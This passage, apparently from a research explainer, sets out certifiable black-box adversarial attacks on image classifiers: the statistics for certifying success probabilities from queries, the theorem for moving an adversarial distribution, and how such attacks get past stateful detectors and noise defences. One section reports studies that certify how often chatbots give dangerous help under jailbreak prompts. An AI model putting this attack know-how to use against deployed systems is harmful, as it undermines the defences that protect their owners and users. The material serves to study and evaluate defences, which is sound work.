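# Certifiable black-box adversarial attacks: guaranteed success probabilities, evasion of detectors, and what they imply for certified defences

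## Background: black-box attacks, the defences against them, and randomized smoothing

A certifiable black-box attack on a machine-learning classifier produces a recipe for random inputs, with a statistically guaranteed lower bound on the chance that the classifier will get any given one wrong. An ordinary attack produces a single altered input, which the attacker knows works because the classifier has already got it wrong. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea and was presented in 2024 at CCS, a computer-security conference. Its mathematics comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers had developed to protect classifiers.

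### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In this field the input is nearly always an image, represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled here to between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, has 3,072 of these numbers. An image from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, has 150,528 at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

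An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier's label for it changes, although a person would still see the same thing. In an example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), a network correctly labels a picture "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels. A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label, such as "bus", and is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label.

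Two measures of the size of a change to an input are in common use. The Euclidean size, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The maximum size, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little, while an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full amount.

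Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 brightness steps, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, the same change is less than one step per value (own calculation). If every value changes by the full ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is about 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 39 on ImageNet (own calculation), close to the ℓ2 limits of 5 and 40 that Hong and colleagues set for the rival attacks in their experiments. The same ℓ2 distance, spread evenly, is therefore a much larger change per value on a small image than on a large one.

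### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full knowledge of a model, including its parameters, can easily compute the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the model's error, then change the image in that direction. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) splits black-box attacks into two classes by what the output contains. In a score-based attack, the output includes the model's confidence in the various labels. In a decision-based attack, which most papers call hard-label, the output is only the predicted label.

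Probability scores make the search much easier than hard labels do. Suppose the model gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.81. An alteration that lowers this to 0.80 doesn't change the label, but the attacker learns that it points the right way. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses little more than this feedback. It picks a random direction, adds a small step along it, keeps the step if the true label's probability falls, and otherwise tries subtracting it. On ImageNet the median untargeted attack took 944 queries. With hard labels, the attacker would learn nothing from the alteration in the example, because the model returns "tiger cat" both before and after it. The label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images that separates one label's region from another's.

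In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on the perturbation. When the attack could see the classifier's scores, it succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries. At the commercial rate they quote, $2.40 per thousand queries, the label-only attack would cost roughly $6,500 per image (own calculation).

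Hard-label attacks now need far fewer queries than they did then, and researchers still treat the setting as the realistic one. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the final decision. The threat model in *GuidedRay* (2026) is typical of current work. It rules out access to scores, gradients, parameters and training data, and gives the attacker the same access whether or not the model is defended.

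### How an empirical attack works

Ordinary attacks are empirical. They search for one misclassified input, and the attacker learns of success only by querying the model with that input. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues is the simplest hard-label example. For an untargeted attack on the tiger cat, the attacker generates an image of random noise and checks that the model labels it as something other than "tiger cat". This image counts as misclassified but looks nothing like a cat, so the attacker gradually moves it towards the original picture while keeping the label from reverting.

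In each step, the attacker first adds a small random change that keeps the image's distance from the original the same, moving it sideways along the boundary, and then moves it slightly towards the original. If the model still returns a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image. If the label has gone back to "tiger cat", the attacker discards the step and draws another. The attacker also uses the model's replies to set the step size. Near an almost flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side, so a much lower share means that the steps are too long. The walk ends when the attacker can no longer move the image appreciably closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

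Later attacks keep this loop but use better methods to choose each step. Many search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest to the original picture, using batches of nearby queries to estimate how the distance changes with direction. Xu and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on one standard network using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. HopSkipJumpAttack, a well-known method from 2020, reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000. A version of their own method without a substitute model reached 25.0 and 3.9.

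An empirical attack sends the model hundreds or thousands of images, most of them nearly identical to an earlier one, and uses previous replies to choose each new image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting such attacks by storing past queries and flagging a new one that lies too close to them. Blacklight is a later detector of this kind. Other defences make the replies less reliable by adding random noise to the model's inputs, internals or outputs, since a little noise near the decision boundary can flip the label and mislead the search.

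Both defences target the attacker's search. A third, adversarial training, changes the model by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It has held up better than most defences, but like the other two it is empirical. Cohen and colleagues observe that, usually, all that is known about such a model's prediction is that a particular attack failed to change it. According to NIST, stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences, which is much of the reason researchers want proofs of robustness.

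### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing supplies one. It starts with any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a second one from it, the smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to it many times over, passes every noisy copy to f, and returns the label that comes up most often. In symbols,

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

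The last expression means that every value in the image gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise scale. This is a lot of noise, with an ℓ2 length of typically about 97 for an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.25 (own calculation).

Such averaging makes the answer stable. If f labels nearly all noisy copies of x correctly, then shifting x a short way produces a cloud of noisy copies that overlaps heavily with the old one, and the majority cannot change at once. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the shift can go. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the true label under noise, and suppose that it exceeds one half. Let Φ be the normal distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. After a shift of ℓ2 length s, the true label's probability is still at least

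Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ).

The proof finds the base classifier that would suffer most from the shift, by an argument like the one behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics. The true label keeps its majority as long as this expression stays above one half, which means as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ is positive. Solving for s gives the certified radius, the distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably cannot change:

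R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, then R is about 0.58, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. At a shift of 0.29, half that radius, the true label has a probability of at least 0.88. At 0.58 the bound falls to one half and the guarantee ends (own calculations). Cohen and colleagues show that the same information cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer shift there is some base classifier that fits everything known about f but whose smoothed version gives a different answer.

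Nobody can compute the true label's probability exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a large sample of noisy copies and uses a binomial lower bound as p_A. The guarantee can then fail, with a small probability that the defender chooses in advance.

The guarantee also comes with lower accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier in the 2019 paper classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% provably correctly under every change of ℓ2 size below 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3.0 required raising σ to 1.00, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%, and only 12% of images were provably classified correctly at that radius. These radii are small compared with the distances black-box attacks often cover on ImageNet, such as the 3.9 that the method of Xu and colleagues needed 10,000 queries to reach.

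The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and implies little about the base classifier on its own. At p_A = 0.99, the base classifier may still mislabel one noisy copy in a hundred, and it may have an adversarial example well inside the certified radius.

### From consistently right to consistently wrong

Smoothing shows that a classifier's answers stay right across a whole distribution of noisy inputs. A certifiable attack shows that they stay wrong. Hong and colleagues define it as follows. Given a classifier f, a clean input x with true label y, and a success threshold p that the attacker chooses, the task is to find a noise distribution centred on some other point x' for which

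P(f(x' + ε) ≠ y) ≥ p,

with every sample a valid image. The distribution is called an adversarial distribution, and the probability on the left is its success probability. Once the attacker has established the inequality, any number of fresh samples come with the same minimum chance of success, and the attacker need not try them on the model first.

The theory of smoothing can be transferred from defence to attack because it assumes little about the base classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any function f, deterministic or random, and uses only how often f returns a label under noise. A hard-label attacker can estimate that frequency by sending noisy images and counting the labels returned.

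The defender starts from a given image and uses smoothing to find how far the guarantee reaches, whereas the attacker must search for a suitable x', preferably one close to x. Smoothing as a defence also requires the correct label to win a majority, but the attacker can set p at any level. In most of their comparisons with other attacks, Hong and colleagues set p at 10%, which allows up to nine in ten samples to fail.

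Earlier black-box attacks also searched over distributions. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, named after natural evolution strategies, estimates a gradient by sampling Gaussian noise around the current image. Its label-only version rates an image by how robust the target label is to random noise. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) is closer to a certifiable attack because it uses the model's scores to learn a distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial, then draws from it until a sample fools the model. Neither method gives a lower bound on the success probability.

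In the 2024 paper, Hong and colleagues use the hard-label threat model, and their attack is mainly untargeted. They consider three kinds of model owner: one who is unaware of adversarial attacks and has no defence, one who expects attacks in general and uses a defence such as adversarial training, and one who knows this particular method and can design a defence against it.

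## Measuring the success probability from queries

To certify an attack, the attacker must show that the classifier mislabels noisy copies of x' at least some fraction of the time, say 10%, without knowing the true error rate. Like a defender who uses smoothing, the attacker can only estimate that rate, by sending a batch of noisy copies, counting the errors and lowering the measured rate to allow for chance.

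### What the definition leaves open

The attack needs a centre x' whose noisy copies receive a label other than the true label y with probability at least p. Hong and colleagues allow noise from any continuous distribution.

The wrong labels can differ from one another. For example, the classifier might label noisy copies of a tiger cat image "bus", "fence" and "lynx". In a targeted version of the attack, most samples would have to receive one chosen label, and Hong and colleagues concede that this would make a suitable distribution harder to find.

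The definition also doesn't limit the distance between x' and the clean image x. A centre of pure static can satisfy it, much as the Boundary Attack can start from static. A certified success probability therefore doesn't indicate whether a person would still see a cat. The search tries to move closer to the original image as a separate goal, while trying to keep the certificate.

### The randomized query

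The attacker first chooses a batch size N and a tolerable probability α of drawing a wrong conclusion from the batch. The attacker then draws N independent noise patterns, adds each one to x', sends the N resulting images to the model and records the number k of answers that differ from y. No image depends on the model's answer to another, so the attacker can send them all at once.

The observed share, k/N, is too optimistic to serve as a guarantee. Suppose that 20 of 50 answers are wrong. The true rate may well be 40%, but it could also be 30%, with a lucky batch. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which goes back to a 1934 paper by two statisticians, is the lowest rate that remains plausible given the count. It is the rate q at which a batch would contain k or more wrong answers with probability exactly α:

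Σ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(N−i) = α, summing over i from k to N.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. If the true success rate were below q, a count of k or more would be even less likely. For 20 wrong answers out of 50 and α = 0.001, q is about 20.1% (own calculation), so a batch in which 40% of the images fooled the model certifies a success probability of only about 20%. The formula uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, so the bound is also valid for small batches.

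The certificate states that a future sample will fool the model with at least the threshold probability p. The error rate α limits the chance that this statement is false. As Cohen and colleagues explain, the bound is no higher than the true rate with probability at least 1 − α over the random draw of the batch. An attacker who tested a thousand unrelated centres once each, at α = 0.001, would expect at most one bound to be too high. Drawing more samples later from a certified distribution doesn't add to this risk, because the certificate is true or false for the distribution as a whole.

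### What a batch can certify

Hong and colleagues set α to 0.001 in all their experiments. With N = 50, certifying a success probability of 10% then takes 14 wrong answers, or 28% of the batch, because 13 give a lower bound of only 9.995% (own calculations). The test is strict towards the attacker, since a distribution with a true success rate of 20% would produce 14 or more wrong answers in only about one batch in nine (own calculation).

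The number of queries limits how high a success probability can be certified. When all N answers are wrong, only one term of the sum remains and the bound becomes α^(1/N). For N = 50 this is 87.1%, so a 50-image batch can never certify 90%. Certifying 90% takes at least 66 queries and certifying 95% takes at least 135, with every answer wrong (own calculations). The same limit applies to certified defences. Cohen and colleagues note that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere.

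The table gives the counts for the batch sizes in the paper, at α = 0.001 (own calculations).

| Noisy copies sent (N) | Wrong answers needed for 10% | Wrong answers needed for 90% | Bound if every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | impossible | 87.1% |
| 500 | 73 | 471 | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 131 | 929 | 99.3% |

These limits explain why Hong and colleagues use larger batches when they set p higher. When they compare their attack with others against the Blacklight detector, two noise defences and adversarial training, they use N = 50, p = 10% and a noise scale of 0.025. Wherever they set p at 90%, they use N = 500 or 1,000. These experiments include the tests against randomized smoothing and most of the studies of the attack's own settings, usually at a noise scale of 0.25.

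A strong guarantee takes many queries. At p = 90% and a noise scale of 0.25, the search on ImageNet averaged about 17 randomized queries per image, which comes to at least 8,500 model queries (own calculation). In the comparisons on ImageNet, the limit was 1,000 queries per image. The paper therefore reports on two rather different attacks, one that uses few queries and has a weak guarantee, and one that uses many and has a strong guarantee. The query counts for the first attack don't apply to the success probability of the second.

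### What "guaranteed before querying" means

Hong and colleagues say the attacker has the guarantee before sending an adversarial example to the model, and they call the samples verification-free. This is correct for an individual sample. Because the noise is independent across thousands of values, a new image will almost never match an earlier one, so the defender has no record of it.

But to get the guarantee, the attacker has already queried the model on other noisy copies of the same centre. In the 10% setting, at least 14 images from a successful batch have already fooled the model, so an attacker who wants just one working image could keep one of those and stop. The certificate provides an additional benefit when the attacker wants images that the model has never seen, or wants a supply of them.

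The success rates in the comparisons measure the share of images for which the attacker ended up with a working example. After certifying a distribution, the attacker may draw samples one at a time and send each to the model until one works, and the paper's query counts include these extra queries. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this last step turns the certifiable attack into an empirical one. It also explains how the attack can succeed on 99% of ImageNet images under the noise defences when the certified minimum chance of success for a single unchecked draw is only 10%.

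Repeated draws connect the two numbers. If each sample works with probability at least p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples works is at least

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 10%, 22 draws give just over a 90% chance of at least one success, and 44 give 99%. An attacker who checks each draw needs ten on average to get a success, or fewer if the true rate is higher (own calculations). A weak certificate is therefore enough for someone who can keep trying, such as a spammer with thousands of pictures to post.

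A certificate for a success probability below 90% is much less useful to an attacker with a single attempt, for example at a face-recognition gate that locks after one failure. That attacker would need a certificate for 90% or more, which takes more queries, or would have to send an image that the model has already mislabelled. The second option takes fewer queries, but it gives up the certifiable attack's distinctive ability to use an image that has not been queried before.

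### The conditions behind the bound

The binomial formula assumes that all N answers are independent and share one error rate. The attacker generates the noise and can easily make it independent. A model with internal randomness also meets these assumptions if it draws new randomness for each query. The bound then applies to the combined error rate from the noise and the model's randomness.

The attacker has less control over whether the model keeps answering in the same way. A certificate covers only the system that answered the batch, so the bound no longer applies if the owner retrains the model the next day. A defender can also corrupt the measurement. If the owner suspects an attack, they might return random labels for three in ten of that user's queries. On ImageNet nearly every random label is wrong, so a batch of 50 would contain about 15 wrong answers. This is enough to certify 10%,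 even at a centre where the real classifier never makes a mistake (own calculation). Blocking queries also disrupts the measurement, because a refused query yields no label to count. Evading detection therefore also helps keep the guarantee valid.

Clipping pixel values does not invalidate the bound. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noisy copies contain pixel values below 0 or above 1. The attacker has to clip these to the nearest valid value, and the resulting images no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. The bound still holds because it applies to any function of the noisy image, including one that clips the image and then classifies it. The batch measures the error rate of this combined function. Hong and colleagues make the same argument for a more drastic step, in which a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) removes noise from the samples before the attacker sends them.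 They treat the denoiser as part of the target model.

The same reasoning covers rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, provided the attacker processes the test batch and the later samples in the same way. Clipping also can't move a sample further from the clean picture, because the clean values lie between 0 and 1 and clipping only moves values outside that range closer to them.

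Hong and colleagues also checked the guarantee directly by drawing 1,000 samples from each of four certified distributions with different thresholds and sending them to the model. The success rates met the certified minimum. With 1,000 samples, a rate near 10% can be estimated to within about two percentage points (own calculation), so the test would probably have exposed a serious mistake in the formula or the code. But four distributions are far too few to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand.

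### Many tests in one search

That error rate applies to a single test, but a search runs many. The attacker tests one centre after another until one passes, then moves the distribution towards the clean image and tests again. Each test could pass only because its batch happened to contain unusually many successes, so more tests mean more chances to accept a centre wrongly. Hong and colleagues derive a confidence level for each move of the distribution, but not for the search as a whole.

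Because a search runs repeated tests, the finished distribution doesn't carry the 99.9% confidence of a single test. Each test uses new noise, so the chance that at least one bound in a search is too high is at most α times the average number of tests. At p = 90% and a noise scale of 0.25, the averages were about 14 tests per image on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet, which gives at most 1.4% and 1.7%. At a noise scale of 0.10 on ImageNet, the average was 33 tests and the limit is 3.3% (own calculations). The true figures are probably lower. In the same experiments, the attack certified the threshold for more than 90% of test images (the certified attack rate), and repeated testing could account for only a small part of that.

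The simplest fix is for the attacker to draw a new batch of samples around the chosen x' after the search has ended and compute the bound from that batch alone. None of the new samples influenced the choice of x', so the error rate is α again, however long the search took. Cohen and colleagues take the same precaution in their certified defence, which guesses the most common label from 100 noisy copies of the input and then estimates that label's probability from 100,000 new ones.

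A fresh test needs some margin between the true success rate and the threshold p. The search brings x' as close to the clean image as the threshold permits, so the true rate at the final point may not be far above p. If the true rate is 20% and the threshold is 10%, a new batch of 50 will usually fail to certify it, but a batch of 500 will almost always succeed (own calculation). An attacker who keeps drawing new batches until one passes reintroduces the original problem.

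The attacker could instead make every test stricter by dividing α by the largest number of tests the search may run. For the bisection version of the search, the paper's limits on the separate stages add up to about 170 tests. With α divided by 170 and N still at 50, certifying a success probability of 10% takes 17 wrong answers instead of 14. For 90%, the minimum batch size rises from 66 to about 115 (own calculations). These increases are small for a statement that covers the whole search, and the stricter test would have been a sensible default.

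*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts and a 99% Clopper-Pearson bound. It states that the confidence applies to each prompt separately, not to all 50 together. If the 50 bounds are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 39% (own calculation).

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies when a small model may answer a question instead of handing it over, and corrects the bound for multiple tests. The procedure certified three combinations of model and test set at a permitted error rate of 20%, but none at 10%. The paper attributes the result at 10% partly to the number of samples that strict guarantees require.

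An ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that N was fixed beforehand, so it doesn't allow for watching the results and stopping as soon as they look good. *CITE* (2026) certifies that a particular answer is the model's most frequent one, and it controls the chance of a false certificate whatever stopping rule the user follows. A bound of this type would let an attacker send noisy copies one by one and stop early at an easy centre.

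### Binomial certificates for language models

The bound works for any system that can be sampled repeatedly and scored as right or wrong, and Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois has applied it to chatbots. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify how often a model gives dangerous help during a conversation of several turns. They start from 68 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each scenario, they build a network of 100 related questions, link those with similar meanings, and define four ways of drawing a random conversation from it. One draws questions independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak, a passage designed to defeat the model's safety training. Two follow links through the network, and the last adjusts the next question according to whether the model has just refused. For each scenario and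 method, the researchers sample 50 conversations, have GPT-4o judge the replies and compute a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

The tests covered six models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-R1 did worst. Its median interval was 72% to 94% on the cybercrime scenarios with independently drawn questions and occasional jailbreak texts. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval on the chemical and biological scenarios was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four methods. Its median interval on cybercrime was higher, at about 20% to 47% under two of the methods.

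Each certificate here covers a distribution that the evaluators specified in advance, without searching for a bad one, so it doesn't involve the repeated tests of an attacker's search. The study as a whole does involve repeated tests, because each model has 272 intervals. At 95% confidence, up to about 14 of them could miss the true rate (own calculation). The intervals are also calculated as if GPT-4o's verdicts were correct. If those verdicts are consistently too harsh or too lenient, more samples won't correct the error.

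Other researchers have built tools around the same calculation. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, including the conversation networks of Wang and colleagues. It draws independent samples and computes the bound automatically. *BEAVER* (2025) uses sampling only in its second step. It first computes, for each prompt, firm limits on the probability that the model's answer obeys a given rule, then uses a Clopper-Pearson interval to estimate what fraction of all prompts is risky.

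Plain sampling works worst when failures are rare. If a batch contains no harmful answers, the lower bound on their probability is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in its own experiments and tries to solve it with a guided search for harmful outputs. After 50 harmless conversations, the upper bound of the two-sided 95% interval is still 7.1% (own calculation), or about one harmful reply in every 14 conversations.

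## Moving the distribution while keeping the guarantee

The first distribution that passes the test is often far from the clean picture. If the attacker starts from random static, the centre x' will typically be at an ℓ2 distance of 112 or more from any ImageNet picture (own calculation). The attacker wants to bring it closer, but has measured the success probability only at the old centre. The attacker could move the centre and send a new batch of queries, but the batch would be wasted if the new centre no longer worked. Hong and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies moves certain to keep the success probability at or above the threshold p, and the attacker can work out these moves without querying the model.

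### The worst case that fits the measurement

Let δ be the move, so that the new centre is x' + δ, and let p_adv be the lower bound on the success probability that the attacker measured at x'. The effect of the move depends on where in the old cloud of noisy images the model makes mistakes, but the attacker has measured only how often it makes them.

Suppose the possible images fall into three regions, A, B and C. Noisy copies of the old centre land in them with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and noisy copies of the new centre with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. The model mislabels half the copies of the old centre. If all the mistakes are in A, moving to the new centre cuts the success probability to 20%. If they are in B and C, the move raises it to 80%. Both cases fit the measured 50%, so the attacker can guarantee only 20%.

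Region A is the worst case because it loses the most probability in the move, relative to what it had. For a general image z, the relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio

L(z) = (density of z under the new distribution) / (density of z under the old one).

The worst possible classifier makes errors on the images where L is smallest, taken in increasing order of L until the errors make up exactly p_adv of the old distribution. These errors form the set S of all images with L(z) ≤ τ, for some cut-off τ. The probability of S under the new distribution is the guaranteed success probability after the move.

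This is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the most powerful test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. The proof is short. Let W be the set of images that the real model mislabels, with an old probability of at least p_adv. Images in W but not in S have a ratio above τ, so their new probability is more than τ times their old one. Images in S but not in W have at most τ times their old probability. Subtracting gives

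new(W) − new(S) ≥ τ [old(W) − old(S)] ≥ 0,

where "old" and "new" stand for the probability of a set under each distribution. The real model therefore does at least as badly after the move as the worst-case classifier.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 expresses this in terms of the noise density φ. If ε is a random draw from φ, the ratio L takes the value φ(ε − δ)/φ(ε) at a noisy copy of the old centre, and φ(ε)/φ(ε + δ) at a noisy copy of the new one. Let H_old and H_new be the cumulative distribution functions of these two random quantities. (Hong and colleagues write Φ₋ and Φ₊, but Φ already stands for the normal distribution here.) If p_adv is at least p, then

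P(f(x' + δ + ε) ≠ y) ≥ p whenever H_new(H_old⁻¹(p_adv)) ≥ p.

The inner step, H_old⁻¹(p_adv), gives the cut-off τ. The outer step gives the probability that a sample from the new distribution has a ratio below τ.

The condition depends on the model only through the measured number p_adv, so the model can be of any kind, as with smoothing. It can even be randomised, which matters for attacks on defences that add noise. Each image then has a probability of being mislabelled, instead of either belonging to W or not. Cohen and colleagues prove the lemma in this more general form by weighting each image by its error probability, and the subtraction works as before.

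### Gaussian noise and the half-space

With Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio is

L(z) = exp[(2δ·(z − x') − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)],

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the move. The only part that varies with z is δ·(z − x'), which measures how far z lies from x' in the direction of the move. The worst-case set S is therefore a half-space, containing everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In this worst case, the attacker is pushing the cloud straight out of the region where the model makes mistakes.

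Along the direction of the move, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to hold p_adv of the old cloud, its boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_adv) ahead of x'. (A negative value means that the boundary is behind x'.) After the move the boundary is closer by ‖δ‖, so the success probability in the worst case is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − ‖δ‖/σ). Requiring this to be at least p gives the permitted move:

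‖δ‖ ≤ σ[Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p)].

At p = ½ the last term is zero and the formula becomes the certified radius of a smoothed classifier.

With σ = 0.25, p_adv = 0.99 and p = 0.90, the two normal quantiles are 2.33 and 1.28, so the attacker can move the centre by about 0.26. With σ = 0.025, p_adv = 0.50 and p = 0.10, the quantiles are 0 and −1.28, so the attacker can move it by only about 0.03 (own calculations).

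Smoothing guarantees can also be derived from differential privacy and information theory, among other methods. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the worst-case approach as the best-performing. As with the certified radius, no better bound is possible from p_adv alone.

For a particular model, though, the bound can be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that gives one label inside a narrow band and another outside it. If the model is right only inside the band and x' lies in the middle of it, any move across the band raises the attacker's success probability, yet the formula may permit only a tiny step. Even with a flat boundary, a move at 60 degrees to the perpendicular lowers the success probability only as much as a perpendicular move half as long (own calculation). This is one reason the attacker's choice of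 direction matters.

### Small noise means small steps

The formula bounds the loss from a move but does not predict it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a matching upper bound on the success rate after the move, with a plus sign in place of the minus. If the true success rate in the second example is exactly 50%, the rate after the move could be anywhere between 10% and 90% (own calculation). The attacker has to send a new randomized query to find out whether the distribution can move again while keeping the guarantee.

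In the refinement stage, the attacker repeatedly measures p_adv, computes the longest permitted move in the chosen direction and moves the centre. The attacker stops when the new bound is no longer above p, the permitted move falls below a tenth of the noise scale, or the limit of 72 moves is reached.

The permitted move is proportional to σ, so this stage is slow at the settings used for comparisons with other attacks (σ = 0.025, N = 50, p = 10%). Even if the model gets all 50 images in a batch wrong, which certifies a success probability of 87.1%, the centre can move by only 0.060. The move of 0.03 in the example requires 37 wrong answers out of 50. Seventy-two moves of the maximum length would bring the centre about 4.3 closer and use 3,600 queries. Within the ImageNet limit of 1,000 queries, 20 batches could move it by at most 1.2 (own calculations). At this noise scale, the attacker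 can use the theorem only for final adjustments and needs another method to cover most of the distance.

More noise speeds up the loop but makes the image much noisier. At a threshold of 90%, raising the noise scale from 0.10 to 0.50 reduced the average number of randomized queries from 32.6 to 8.3 on ImageNet and from 18.3 to 11.4 on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues attribute this reduction to the longer steps.

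An attacker could do without the theorem by moving the centre, testing it and going back if the test fails. Hong and colleagues' bisection search for the first stage of the attack works this way. Trial and error permits much larger moves, since the attacker doesn't have to allow for the worst possible model, but each failed test uses up a full batch. With the theorem, the attacker knows that a move is safe before running the next batch.

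If the last batch fails to certify the final centre, the search loop stops, but the algorithm still returns that centre. The guarantee then comes from the previous batch and the theorem.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

The Gaussian case is unusually simple because only the length of the move matters. With most other noise, the two ratio distributions also depend on the move's direction and have no convenient formula, but the attacker can estimate them by simulation. For a trial move δ, the attacker draws many noise vectors, computes both ratios for each, finds the cut-off τ from the first set of ratios, and calculates the share of the second set that falls below τ. If that share is above p, the attacker tries a longer move, and otherwise a shorter one.

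The method comes from a defence, *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022), which proved a version of the theorem that uses the same two ratios to give a certified radius for any continuous noise. Its simulated radii closely matched the known formulas for Gaussian, Laplace and several other kinds of noise. The defender's calculation is harder than the attacker's because a certified radius has to hold in every direction. *UniCR* therefore searches for the most dangerous direction, whereas an attacker who has already chosen a direction only needs to calculate how far to move.

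The theorem as stated has a gap, however. Its proof chooses τ so that exactly p_adv of the old distribution has a ratio at or below it, which can be impossible when many samples share the same ratio. This can happen with Laplace noise, which Hong and colleagues list among the kinds the theorem covers. If a move changes a single pixel value by a tenth of the Laplace scale parameter, half of all samples from the old distribution have the same ratio, about 0.905. For a measured success probability of 30%, the formula then gives 45%, although the true worst case after the move is 27% (own calculations). Counting only as many of the tied samples as it takes to reach p_adv fixes this. Ties have almost no effect for moves spread over thousands of pixel values.

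When a move is spread out in this way, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it is approximately normal whatever the noise. The permitted move then has the same form as in the Gaussian case, but with σ replaced by a step scale of 1/√I, where I is the Fisher information of the noise, a standard measure of how strongly a small shift changes a density. The step scale is at most the standard deviation of the noise, and equals it only when the noise is Gaussian (own calculation). Gaussian noise therefore allows the longest steps for a given standard deviation.

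Hong and colleagues ran their attack with a threshold of 90% and five kinds of noise, not including Laplace, each adjusted to a typical size of 0.25 per value. Generalized normal noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z/a|^b), which is Gaussian at b = 2. The table gives their averages next to the step scale from the approximation (own calculation).

| Noise | Step scale | Randomized queries, CIFAR-10 | Randomized queries, ImageNet | Mean distance, ImageNet | Sample distance, ImageNet |
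|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.250 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 87.5 |
| Generalized normal, b = 1.5 | 0.239 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 |
| Generalized normal, b = 3 | 0.235 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 88.5 |
| Hyperbolic secant | 0.225 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 85.6 |
| Cauchy | 0.028 | 32.8 | 59.9 | 23.9 | 46.2 |

Only Cauchy noise stands out. Most of its values are very small and a few are enormous, but clipping to the valid pixel range removes most of the effect of the large ones. The samples end up at roughly half the distance of the Gaussian ones, but the steps are about nine times shorter and the search takes two to three and a half times as many randomized queries. A true Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so the figure of 0.25 must depend on some cut-off in how the noise was generated. Hong and colleagues conclude that no distribution is clearly best, because a smaller change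 to the picture requires more queries.

### How much confidence the simulation allows

Simulation introduces an error of its own, since a finite number of noise vectors gives only approximate versions of H_old and H_new. Theorem 2 addresses this. If the noise density decreases away from zero, the attacker can find a move in any given direction that brings the guaranteed success probability down to exactly p, with confidence

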